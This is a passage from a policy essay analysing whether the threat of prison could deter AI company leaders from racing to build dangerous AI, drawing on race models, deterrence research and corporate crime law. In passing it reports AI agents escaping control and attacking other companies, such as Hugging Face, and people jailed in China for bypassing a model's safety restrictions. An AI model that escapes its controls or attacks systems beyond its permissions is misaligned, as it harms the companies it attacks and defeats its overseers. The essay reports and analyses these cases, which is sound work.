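Armstrong and colleagues did not include punishment, but it is simple to add. Suppose that the leader whose team causes a disaster faces an expected penalty of k, which is the chance of prison multiplied by how bad prison is. A k of 1 is as bad as the difference between building a successful AI and causing a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives

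s = (k + μ × (1 + k) / n) / (e + k)

With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, a penalty of 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 17 per cent, and a penalty of 1 reduces it to zero. With five teams, a penalty of 1 cuts the chance only from 80 to 30 per cent, and reducing it to zero takes a penalty of 4. If the disaster would kill the leader, these penalties are very heavy, and the courts might not survive to impose them.

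A conduct offence works better than a result offence in a crowded race. Suppose the law punishes teams in proportion to how many precautions they are missing, whether or not they win. With five teams, complete safety then requires an expected penalty of only 0.8 for taking no precautions. A result offence would rarely apply to any given leader, because four of the five teams lose the race and cannot cause the disaster.

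The law might also bind only one of two teams, as an American law would if the other were Chinese. If the bound leader faces a penalty of 1, he raises his safety level from 50 to 92 per cent, and his chance of winning falls from 50 to 36 per cent. The unbound team also becomes safer, going from 50 to 76 per cent, because it can now win while taking fewer risks. The overall chance of disaster falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

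This is more encouraging than the usual warning that a law binding only one team just lets another team win. But it depends on the unbound team fearing a disaster as much as its rival does, and realising that it has room to be careful. If the unbound team stays at 50 per cent regardless, the bound leader wins only 22 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only to 43 per cent. A leader who believes his rivals are reckless would expect something like this second outcome.

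People may respond to the race less calmly than the model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the private risk that participants ran by developing unsafely, which is roughly what a prison term would add. But its main findings concerned the opponent's behaviour, the participant's position in the race and the momentum of the first round. They came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

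### Leaders who accept a chance of catastrophe

Several leaders continue to build AI despite having said that it might kill everyone, presumably including themselves. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent in February 2025. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. In July 2025 Hassabis said only that the risk was more than zero and probably not negligible.

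Amodei has since objected to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In November 2026 he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Some of his researchers were far more pessimistic. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reported their warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* reports that in a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5 per cent, and a tenth of them put it at 25 per cent or higher.

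Someone who accepts a 20 per cent chance of dying may still fear prison, because he may think that the danger exists whatever he does, whereas he will go to prison only if he breaks the law. Tan formalises this difference with a model in which two players race to deploy a powerful AI, and a catastrophe would harm both equally, no matter who caused it. When a player compares going first with letting the other go first, the catastrophe therefore cancels out.

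Suppose a leader values winning at 100 points and his own death at minus 1,000, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe no matter who deploys first.

- **He deploys first:** 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10
- **His rival deploys first:** −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

He goes ahead because doing so leaves him 90 points better off than not doing so, even though he expects to lose on balance. The difference would still be 90 points if he considered death a thousand times worse. Prison would change the difference because it falls only on him. If he considers a sentence as bad as losing 300 points, less than a third as bad as dying, a 30 per cent chance of serving it would be enough to stop him, even if he kept everything he gained.

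The cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, at the same time and with the same risk. If waiting would give everyone longer to make the AI safe, a leader who fears death has a reason to wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the leader helps create the danger he claims he cannot avoid. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a high enough risk of disaster rules out a perpetual race. Tan's result therefore shows how a leader could fear both death and prison and still race, but it does not show that any particular leader thinks this way.

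Alternatively, some leaders may care less about dying than most people do. In July 2025 Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He seemed to regard AI's arrival as certain. But someone so curious about the outcome might particularly dislike being in prison while it happens.

The reply works less well for a leader who thinks he is safer than his rivals. If he believes the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent when he deploys and 20 per cent when his rival does, letting the rival go first costs him 200 points instead of 100. The gain from going first rises from 90 points to 190:

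gain = 0.9 × 100 + (0.2 − 0.1) × 1,000 = 190

Tan calls the second part the "saviour premium". Deterring the leader now takes a 63 per cent chance of prison. If he also cares about everyone else who would die, and counts the catastrophe as minus 10,000 points, the gain is 1,090 points and even certain prison would not deter him. The leaders most worried about AI could therefore be the hardest to deter, provided they trust themselves much more than they trust their competitors.

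### Offers to slow down together

The same example shows why leaders might welcome a law that bound them all. If neither player deployed, the leader who sees a 10 per cent danger would get 0 points. That is better than the −10 he expects from winning, so he would keep to a joint pause without any threat of prison.

A more optimistic leader would still need a threat of punishment to hold him back. If he puts the danger at 5 per cent, deploying during a pause is worth 45 points to him, so deterring him takes a 15 per cent chance of the 300-point sentence. If his rival is free to deploy, going first is worth 95 points, and deterring him takes a 32 per cent chance. Binding the rival therefore roughly halves the chance of punishment needed to deter him.

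Leaders have repeatedly said they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it, and Amodei said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if China were not in the race. In his September essay, Amodei proposed steps that require different levels of cooperation. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries to agree, and a global slowdown would require authoritarian governments to cooperate too.

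Altman and Musk backed Dario Amodei on the same day, and Hassabis did so soon after. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that these replies fell short of a full endorsement. Altman promised to match the outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". A leader who makes a conditional offer doesn't have to act until the condition is met, so one who expects others to refuse can make the offer without meaning it.

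Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei do not simply agree to pause together, since all four say the danger is huge. One obstacle is competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a promise by rivals to slow development as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Another obstacle is that any company could cheat. Amodei argued in September that the most effective approach was to regulate all American frontier companies, including those unwilling to cooperate. In November he said compliance should be mandatory because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

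A criminal law would address both obstacles. Companies obeying the same statute do not need an agreement with one another, and each leader would know that his competitors risked prison for cheating. If the offers are sincere, the threat might rarely force leaders to act against their wishes, because its main purpose would be to reassure each of them that the others will comply.

China is the difficult case because an American law would leave a leader who mainly fears a Chinese company as eager to go first as before, unless he thought the United States was far enough ahead to wait. Amodei believes it is for now, at least if American companies slow down together and the government restricts China's access to advanced chips. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the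 Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Countries may also have selfish reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race, at a safety level of 85 per cent, or pause. Suppose they are equally matched and that this level means a 15 per cent chance of losing everything. A country certain to win the race against a paused rival would still do better to pause too if the loser's payoff were more than 70 per cent of the winner's. The argument for racing therefore depends on losing being much worse than winning, as leaders who warn about authoritarian AI believe it is.

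Amodei's offer to stop alone is the hardest to assess. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saw no explanation of why Amodei would recognise that moment if it came. Amodei would stand to lose $20 billion and his life's work by reaching that conclusion, which makes it easy to avoid.

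### Evidence from committed offenders

People who commit crimes for a cause offer a rough test of whether punishment deters someone with a large G. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) estimated whether the risk of a new attack rose or fell after each of six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. The measures were a curfew in Belfast, imprisonment without trial, a large military operation, a policy of treating paramilitaries as ordinary criminals, and two operations in which soldiers killed members of the Irish Republican Army.

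Only Operation Motorman was followed by a significant fall in attacks. The other measures either made no clear difference or were followed by more attacks, which the researchers called a backlash. Motorman sent thousands of soldiers into areas that paramilitaries had controlled, so part of its effect probably came from making attacks harder to carry out rather than from fear of punishment. Of these measures, the policy of treating paramilitaries as ordinary criminals is the most like a new criminal law. Prisoners protested against it for years, and ten died on hunger strike in 1981.

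The study was not an experiment, so other events in the conflict may have influenced the results. It also counted attacks, so it cannot distinguish people who ignored the threat of prison from new recruits angered by how soldiers treated their neighbours.

Offering people a material benefit to compromise on a sacred value, meaning one they refuse to trade for money, can increase their opposition. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) presented about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students with hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something important, such as land or the right of return. When a deal included a material benefit, participants who considered the issue sacred reacted with more anger and more support for violence. Both reactions weakened when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

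Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) ran a comparable experiment with Iranians. It is more relevant here because it concerned a technology and included penalties as well as rewards. For a small minority, nuclear energy had become a sacred value, and both the rewards and the penalties increased their anger and disapproval of a deal. However, the participants were answering a questionnaire and did not have to choose between the programme and prison.

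AI executives should be easier to deter than these groups. They live comfortably, and their companies depend on investors, customers and employees who may not share their commitment. A jailed chief executive would also be more likely to embarrass his community than to become a hero to it, as a jailed paramilitary could. Amodei's willingness to slow down suggests that building AI quickly is not a sacred value for him.

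Backlash is most likely if leaders or their employees think the law is unjust, for instance because it punishes honest mistakes or singles out one company. Some engineers might then admire a convicted leader, and others might move abroad. Amodei himself has asked for binding rules, so he would find it harder to dismiss a law based on those rules as an attack on his cause.

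## How likely the punishment is to arrive

A break-even probability is useful only beside an estimate of p, the probability of punishment. For a dangerous decision to end in prison, someone outside the company has to discover the act, a prosecutor has to charge an individual, a court has to convict, and the leader has to serve the sentence. If each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened,

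p = chance of discovery × chance of charge × chance of conviction × chance of serving the term

For example,

p = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 8.4 per cent

All four inputs are assumptions, because no country has prosecuted enough AI leaders to measure them. Figures for other crimes suggest they are reasonable. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) found that prosecutors had charged individuals in 34 per cent of 306 federal settlements with companies, and that most of those charged were below the top level. According to the Pew Research Center, federal courts convicted about 83 per cent of the defendants who went to trial in 2022. The 0.7 assumed above is lower because an AI leader would have excellent lawyers and the law would be new.

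The founder in the earlier example has $20 billion and would give up 90 per cent of it to avoid a long sentence. For him, an 8.4 per cent chance of prison would outweigh the $1 billion gain from avoiding a six-month delay. That chance is four times the break-even probability if he has log utility, and it also exceeds the 5.3 per cent break-even if he is risk-neutral. But it would not deter him if he stood to double his fortune, because it is far below the break-even probability for that gain, which is 23 per cent with log utility and 53 per cent with risk neutrality.

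The decision to charge has the most room for improvement. Making one step certain and leaving the others alone would raise p to

- **Discovery:** 16.8 per cent
- **Charge:** 28 per cent
- **Conviction:** 12 per cent
- **Serving the term:** 10.5 per cent

### Discovering the act

A skipped safety test may leave no trace outside the company, whereas an attack on another company is hard to hide. Even the company may not know what its models have done. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Anthropic noticed three intrusions by its own models only when it reviewed old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Victims may not push for an investigation either. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. He also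 cites a legal analysis that found the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the attack.

Finding out who made the decisions behind an incident is harder still. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has investigated the incidents extensively and openly. Criminal investigators could go further by searching offices and offering junior staff immunity, but executives could still refuse to testify against themselves.

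### Finding one person to charge

Knowledge inside an AI company is spread across many people. One team may train a model, another test it and a third build the environment it escapes from, while the chief executive sees only a summary. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) relates this to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible.

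In a Florida case unrelated to AI, a grand jury concluded that $10 million of public money had been misappropriated but charged nobody because nobody would take responsibility, according to CBS News' *Questions persist over Hope Florida grand jury's failure to hold anyone accountable*. Key witnesses said they could not remember who had made the decisions. Two former prosecutors told CBS that the investigation had not been serious or thorough, so a more determined prosecutor might have found someone to charge.

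This problem protects some AI leaders more than others. Musk controls most of the votes in SpaceX, so he could hardly claim that someone else had the final say on a release. Hassabis could point to his superiors at Alphabet.

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged a frontier AI leader over harm done by a model. Florida has come closest in the United States. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, after learning that the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University had consulted ChatGPT. In September he conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), and said his office was looking at how far executives were involved. FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies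 over chatbot crimes* reported that he was also preparing more subpoenas.

In France, the Paris prosecutor asked judges in May to place Musk under formal investigation, which can lead to a trial. The case covers alleged manipulation of algorithms on his social network X and sexual deepfakes made by xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk ignored a summons in April and has called the investigation politically motivated. The judges could issue a warrant in his absence, but they would need American help to bring him to France. A deputy prosecutor was still calling for him to be placed under formal investigation in late August, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

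Other American cases are civil and so easier to win, because the state does not have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt. Libnanews' *Grok* reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X in November over sexualised images from Grok. Florida's separate lawsuit against Altman alleges "reckless and willful conduct", according to International Business Times Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

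People who run much smaller AI products have already gone to prison in China. On 3 December a Shanghai court upheld sentences of four years and eighteen months for the two people behind AlienChat, a companion app whose chatbot produced obscene conversations, according to the Chinese newspaper 扬子晚报 (*国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判*, 2026). Another Chinese court sentenced six people to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for a similar service (Global Times' *Six jailed in China for using AI 'jailbreak' restrictions*). Both groups had deliberately bypassed an existing model's safety restrictions, so neither could plausibly claim to have been surprised by the model's output.

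### What the leader wanted, knew or should have known

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The leader who approved its release could have acted with

- **Intent:** he wanted the agent to cause the harm.
- **Recklessness:** he knew there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk of such harm and released the agent anyway.
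- **Negligence:** he did not recognise the risk, but a reasonable executive in his position would have.

Intent will rarely be present, because AI leaders do not want their products to kill people. Recklessness is more realistic, but proving it requires evidence of what a particular person knew. Mondaq's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* suggests that prosecutors would look for internal warnings, followed by design choices that ignored them. In a civil case, a New Mexico jury saw such evidence before finding Meta liable for harm to children. Florida has demanded two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence. According to The New Indian Express' *'Utter disregard for the risk to human life'*, the state's civil complaint alleges that OpenAI's own documents warned that the model could coach people in committing crimes, and that Altman overruled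 the safety staff. If Florida could prove that, it would have much of the evidence it needs to show recklessness.

Several leaders have said publicly that AI might kill everyone, but this general belief does not prove that a leader knew about a specific risk from a specific release. A leader accused of recklessness could also argue that the risk was justified because a less careful rival would otherwise have released its system first.

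OpenAI responded to the California lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). In a criminal trial, that argument could help a leader, because it is harder to show that he fell far below the industry's normal standard if all the labs take similar risks. It could also hurt him, because he can't easily claim he was unaware of a problem that all the labs know about.

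In some cases there may be no guilty person to punish. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) uses the term "Hard AI Crimes" for harms that would be crimes if a person committed them, but for which no identifiable person is criminally to blame. The paper considers punishing the AI itself and concludes that modest changes to the laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better.

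### Tracing harm through a model's behaviour

A prosecutor also has to prove that the leader's decision caused the harm. In the Florida shooting, the gunman himself chose to attack, and courts often treat another person's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. Florida might avoid this obstacle by arguing that OpenAI aided the crime, since state law holds anyone who aids, abets or counsels a criminal equally responsible. However, the state would normally have to prove that someone at OpenAI meant to help.

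Causation may be simpler when an agent attacks a company without being told to, because there is no human criminal in between. The defence could still argue that the agent would have behaved the same way if the leader had taken every reasonable precaution. Investigators could test this by running the same model again with the missing safeguard in place, if the company has kept the right version of the model and the data it used. Abbott and Sarch warn that this may be impractical, and that investigators may be able to establish what an AI did but not why.

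The Chinese courts had an easier task because the defendants had shaped the output themselves. In the AlienChat case, the trial court found that the developers knew about the obscene content and had technical control over the system, according to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026). Even so, prosecutors and the courts disagreed about which crime had been committed. Prosecutors charged one of the developers with distributing obscene material, the trial court convicted him of producing it, and the appeal court convicted him of both (IT之家's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*).

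### Executives who fail to prevent a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American prosecutors can convict an executive of certain crimes without proving what he knew. He can be guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case against the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The Court reaffirmed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975), after inspectors found rats in a warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Park, the chain's president, had delegated the problem to subordinates, but the Court held that he could still be guilty. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

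This would solve much of the "many hands" problem, because a prosecutor would only need to know who was in charge. But the punishments have been light. Dotterweich received a $500 fine and 60 days' probation, and Park paid $250.

Prison sentences under the doctrine are rare and short. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made 56,000 people ill. They pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year, and a judge gave each three months. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. One of the two judges in the majority upheld them because the DeCosters had been negligent, so the decision only weakly supports imprisoning an executive who did nothing wrong.

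Suppose that extending the doctrine to AI doubled the chance of a charge to 0.6 and raised the chance of conviction to 0.9. The probability of prison would then be

p = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 21.6 per cent

For a founder with $20 billion and log utility, this probability of prison would offset a $1 billion gain if he considered the sentence at least as bad as losing about $3.2 billion. At the original 8.4 per cent, he would have to consider it at least as bad as losing about $8.3 billion. The doctrine therefore strengthens the threat only if the sentence remains reasonably frightening. A founder might well give up $8.3 billion to avoid 20 years in prison, but it is less clear that he would give up $3.2 billion to avoid three months.

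Congress could try to combine the doctrine with long sentences, but Slabe explains that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability crimes, which require no guilty state of mind, to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Krook nevertheless favours strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

A negligence standard is a possible compromise. Slabe helped introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia. Under these laws, company officers can go to prison for up to 25 years if their negligence causes a worker's death. For AI, he proposes an offence aimed at companies rather than executives. A company would be guilty if its AI system caused serious harm, unless it could prove it had taken reasonable precautions. He expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

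### Pardons and political influence

A convicted leader may still avoid prison if the president pardons him. Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck company Nikola, was convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors with false claims about its technology. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he remained free during his appeal, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025 before he had served any of the sentence. Milton and his wife had donated more than $1.8 million to Trump's re-election effort shortly before the 2024 election. Trump said prosecutors had targeted Milton for supporting him.

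The pardon also ended prosecutors' request that the court make Milton pay investors about $680 million. A leader who expects similar treatment may therefore worry less about both going to prison and losing the gains.

Suppose an AI leader thinks that the possibility of a pardon halves his chance of serving the sentence, from 0.8 to 0.4. His p then falls from 8.4 to 4.2 per cent. That would still deter the founder with log utility from protecting a $1 billion gain, but it would no longer deter the risk-neutral founder.

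Frontier AI leaders are much richer than Milton, and their companies matter more to the government. Political influence can also help them before a conviction, because the president appoints the people who run the Department of Justice. An administration that sees AI as a race with China may not want to imprison the head of a leading American company.

An AI leader cannot count on a pardon. Trump pardoned the cryptocurrency billionaire Changpeng Zhao only after Zhao had served his sentence, and the White House has refused to pardon Sam Bankman-Fried. A prosecution can take longer than a presidential term, so a leader would have to guess who will be in office when he needs the pardon. A president also cannot pardon state crimes, so the threat of prosecution by states such as Florida and California is harder to dismiss.

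### Three ways a gamble on dangerous AI can end

A dangerous AI project could succeed and bring its leader great wealth or power. It could cause a harm that society survives, such as a long blackout. Or it could cause a catastrophe after which no court functions. A result offence, which applies only once harm has occurred, can lead to prison only in the second case.

| Outcome | Result offence | Conduct offence |
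|---|---|---|
| Success | No harm, so no crime | A crime, though prosecutors may be reluctant to charge a powerful and admired leader |
| Harm society survives | A crime that courts can punish | A crime that courts can punish |
| Catastrophe | No court left to punish it | Punishable only beforehand |

Suppose a reckless release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm that society survives. Such a harm would be hard to miss, so the chance of discovery might rise from 50 to 95 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of prison under a result offence is

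0.1 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.6 per cent

This is too low to cancel even the $1 billion gain for the founder with log utility, although he might hold back because a disaster would reduce the value of his shares. Public anger could make a criminal charge more likely, but p could not exceed 10 per cent even if every such harm led to prison.

A result offence can also favour the more dangerous of two projects:

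| | Success | Harm society survives | Catastrophe | Chance of prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Project B | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.8% |

Project B is five times as likely as Project A to end in catastrophe, but it carries a lower risk of prison. Fear of dying would push most leaders toward Project A. That fear would have less effect on a leader who believes a rival would create the same danger anyway.

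### Punishing conduct before the outcome

Prosecutors can charge a conduct offence without waiting for a disaster or proving what caused it. Lawmakers could make it a crime to train a powerful model in breach of a licence, conceal the results of safety tests, or recklessly expose people to serious danger.

Two of these ideas have close equivalents in existing law. Many states punish reckless endangerment, which means knowingly creating an unjustified risk of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. Lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison. California can also imprison managers for up to three years if they know of a serious hidden danger in a product and don't report it in time. But that law covers only dangers that a suitable agency regulates, which may exclude most AI models.

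Even for a conduct offence, prison might come too late to deter a leader who expects AI to transform the world within two years. If a trial and appeals take four years, he may think that he will have won, or that the courts will have disappeared, before anyone can imprison him.

The main objection to a conduct offence is that it needs a clear standard of safe conduct. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 per cent. AI has no comparable limit, and experts disagree about which tests a model should pass before release. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. A vague law could also deter careful leaders from useful work and let reckless ones argue that they had met the standard.

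A licence could replace the vague duty to be safe with specific conditions, such as passing certain tests or keeping a model off the internet during training. Breaches would be fairly easy to prove. But the regulator would have to update the conditions often, and a leader could follow all of them while ignoring a danger nobody foresaw when writing them.

Concealment is easier to define, because a court only has to decide whether the leader was honest about the test results, not how safe a model should be. A law against concealment might encourage companies to run fewer tests, and it would not apply to a leader who publishes alarming results and releases the model anyway.

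## What executives have done when prison was a real threat

American executives who fix prices or sign false accounts can already go to prison, as can British bankers and South Korean employers whose decisions end in disaster. Their behaviour is the closest available test of whether the threat of prison deters people who run companies. There is much less evidence on this than on ordinary crime, where researchers largely agree that the chance of getting caught deters more than the length of the sentence.

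### Certainty and severity in ordinary crime

The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2017) reviewed the modern research in *Reforming Criminal Justice* and narrowed Beccaria's claim about the certainty of punishment to the certainty of being caught. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary of his conclusions for policymakers, calls that certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reached a similar view in *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economic literature. They found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better jobs, but much less evidence that it responds to harsher punishment.

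Nagin's conclusion suggests that people respond mainly to the risk of being discovered. If so, making charges more likely may deter AI leaders less than the earlier arithmetic implies.

Longer sentences do reduce crime somewhat. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years to life, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by 17 to 20 per cent. That is a modest fall for such a large increase in the penalty. Francesco Drago and colleagues (2009), who studied the same Italian pardon as Mastrobuoni and Rivers, found that each extra month of expected prison time cut reoffending by about 1.3 per cent.

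A newer review by Damon Petrich and colleagues (2021) combined 116 studies and found that people sent to prison were no less likely to reoffend than people given other sentences. This finding is about offenders after their release, so it is weak evidence of how much someone who has never been to prison fears it.

Most research on severity compares long sentences with longer ones. An executive is more likely to care about the difference between a fine and any time in prison, especially if Polinsky and Shavell are right that the first year is the worst.

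### Studies of corporate crime

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) carried out the first systematic review of what prevents crime by companies and their managers in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They calculated 25 average effects from 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and penalties. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

The result most relevant to prison is the correlation between punitive sanctions and offending by individuals. It averaged 0.029 across eleven studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation that small would explain less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the variation in offending. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so the data are compatible with either a modest deterrent effect or a small increase in crime. Six further studies that compared groups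 of people had similar results.

Experiments and studies that controlled for other influences tended to find weaker deterrence. Studies using self-reports tended to find stronger deterrence than studies using official records, possibly because official records miss undiscovered crimes.

Only combinations of measures had a small but consistent effect, with average correlations of 0.096 for individuals and 0.114 for companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) confirmed this in *What Works?*, a follow-up that drew on 58 studies. The category also includes surveys that merged people's answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection into a single score, so it is not a clean test of whether governments should combine inspections with prosecutions.

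Simpson and colleagues called the basic findings of their review "inconclusive". The research organisation 3ie lists its confidence in the review as high, but the underlying studies are weak. Nearly half of the effects concerned environmental offences, for which the usual penalty is a fine on the company. The review therefore gives no good reason to believe either that prison deters executives or that it doesn't.

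### Four laws that threaten executives with prison

| Law | What an executive can go to prison for | Longest term | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act (United States, 1890) | Agreeing with competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets | 10 years | Many prison terms since the 1970s |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act (United States, 2002) | Certifying accounts he knows to be false | 20 years | Few cases, and an acquittal in the best-known trial |
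| Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act (United Kingdom, 2013) | A decision that causes a bank to fail | 7 years | No known prosecution |
| Serious Accidents Punishment Act (South Korea, 2021) | Neglecting safety duties so that a worker dies | 30 years, the general Korean limit | Many convictions, few people in prison |

### Price-fixing in the United States

Nobody went to prison for price-fixing during the Sherman Act's first seventy years, according to *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2012). The first prison terms came in a case about hand tools, when a court sentenced four men to ninety days each. Congress raised the maximum sentence from one year to three in 1974 and to ten in 2004. The average sentence rose from 8 months in the 1990s to 24 months between 2010 and 2015, according to *Plea Negotiations and Sentencing*.

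Prosecutors have also charged people near the top of companies. In one year in the mid-2000s, they charged thirty individuals, including six owners, a chief executive, four presidents and twelve vice-presidents.

Werden and colleagues, who all worked for the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, write that prosecutors and defence lawyers see almost daily that individuals "would gladly pay whatever they have to stay out of prison". They also report that a senior executive told a former head of the division he was not worried "as long as you are only talking about money". The executive said the company could look after him in that case, but could do nothing about the loss of his liberty.

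These accounts show what executives want once prosecutors have caught them, which is not the same as what they feared when they agreed to fix prices. The officials also had an interest in saying their policy worked. But the accounts support Coffee against Posner in cases where the employer would repay the fine.

The most persuasive evidence comes from cartels that avoided the United States. Hammond (2005), in *Ten Strategies For Winning The Fight Against Hardcore Cartels*, told officials from other countries that his division had recently discovered numerous cartels that operated around the world but kept out of the American market because they feared detection and punishment there. Since the same people were willing to break the law elsewhere, their general honesty or taste for risk cannot explain the difference. But the United States also let victims sue for three times their losses, and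 its prosecutors were unusually good at finding cartels, so the threat of prison may not fully explain why these cartels stayed out.

The threat of prison also helped expose cartels. Since 1993, the first company to confess to a cartel before prosecutors know about it automatically escapes criminal penalties, and so do its executives who cooperate. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. Under an earlier, less generous policy, the division received about one leniency application a year. After the change, investigations assisted by companies that confessed accounted for over 90 per cent of the fines. Werden and colleagues consider the threat of prison the greatest incentive for individuals to come forward. In the deterrence condition, a larger D can therefore also raise p.

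Nathan Miller (2009) tested the effect of the 1993 policy using twenty years of cartel cases. The number of cartels discovered jumped after the change and then fell below its earlier level. This pattern is consistent with the policy first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, but the fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding.

All the enforcement figures have the same ambiguity. A year with few penalties can mean that executives are obeying the law or that prosecutors are missing their crimes, and nobody can count the undiscovered cartels to find out which. Mondaq reports that American criminal penalties for cartels fell to a record low of $2 million in one year. Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the antitrust division opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in the 2025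 financial year, and that the prison time it secured rose by more than 1,200 per cent.

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act after accounting frauds brought down Enron and WorldCom. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if he does so wilfully. The requirement was meant to make it harder for chief executives to blame their subordinates, a defence that prosecutors would also face at an AI company.

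The first big trial for certifying false accounts was that of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. He later went to prison in an unrelated bribery case. An executive who signs the accounts takes responsibility for them, but prosecutors still have to prove that he knew they were false. They have rarely brought the charge since Scrushy's trial.

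Executives may have changed their behaviour anyway. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates more and more until 2002 and much less afterwards. But the companies began to manage their profits in other ways, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These methods can hurt a company more than a misleading estimate does, but they are generally legal.

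Similarly, if an AI law threatened leaders with prison for releasing a model that had failed a safety test, some might choose easier tests.

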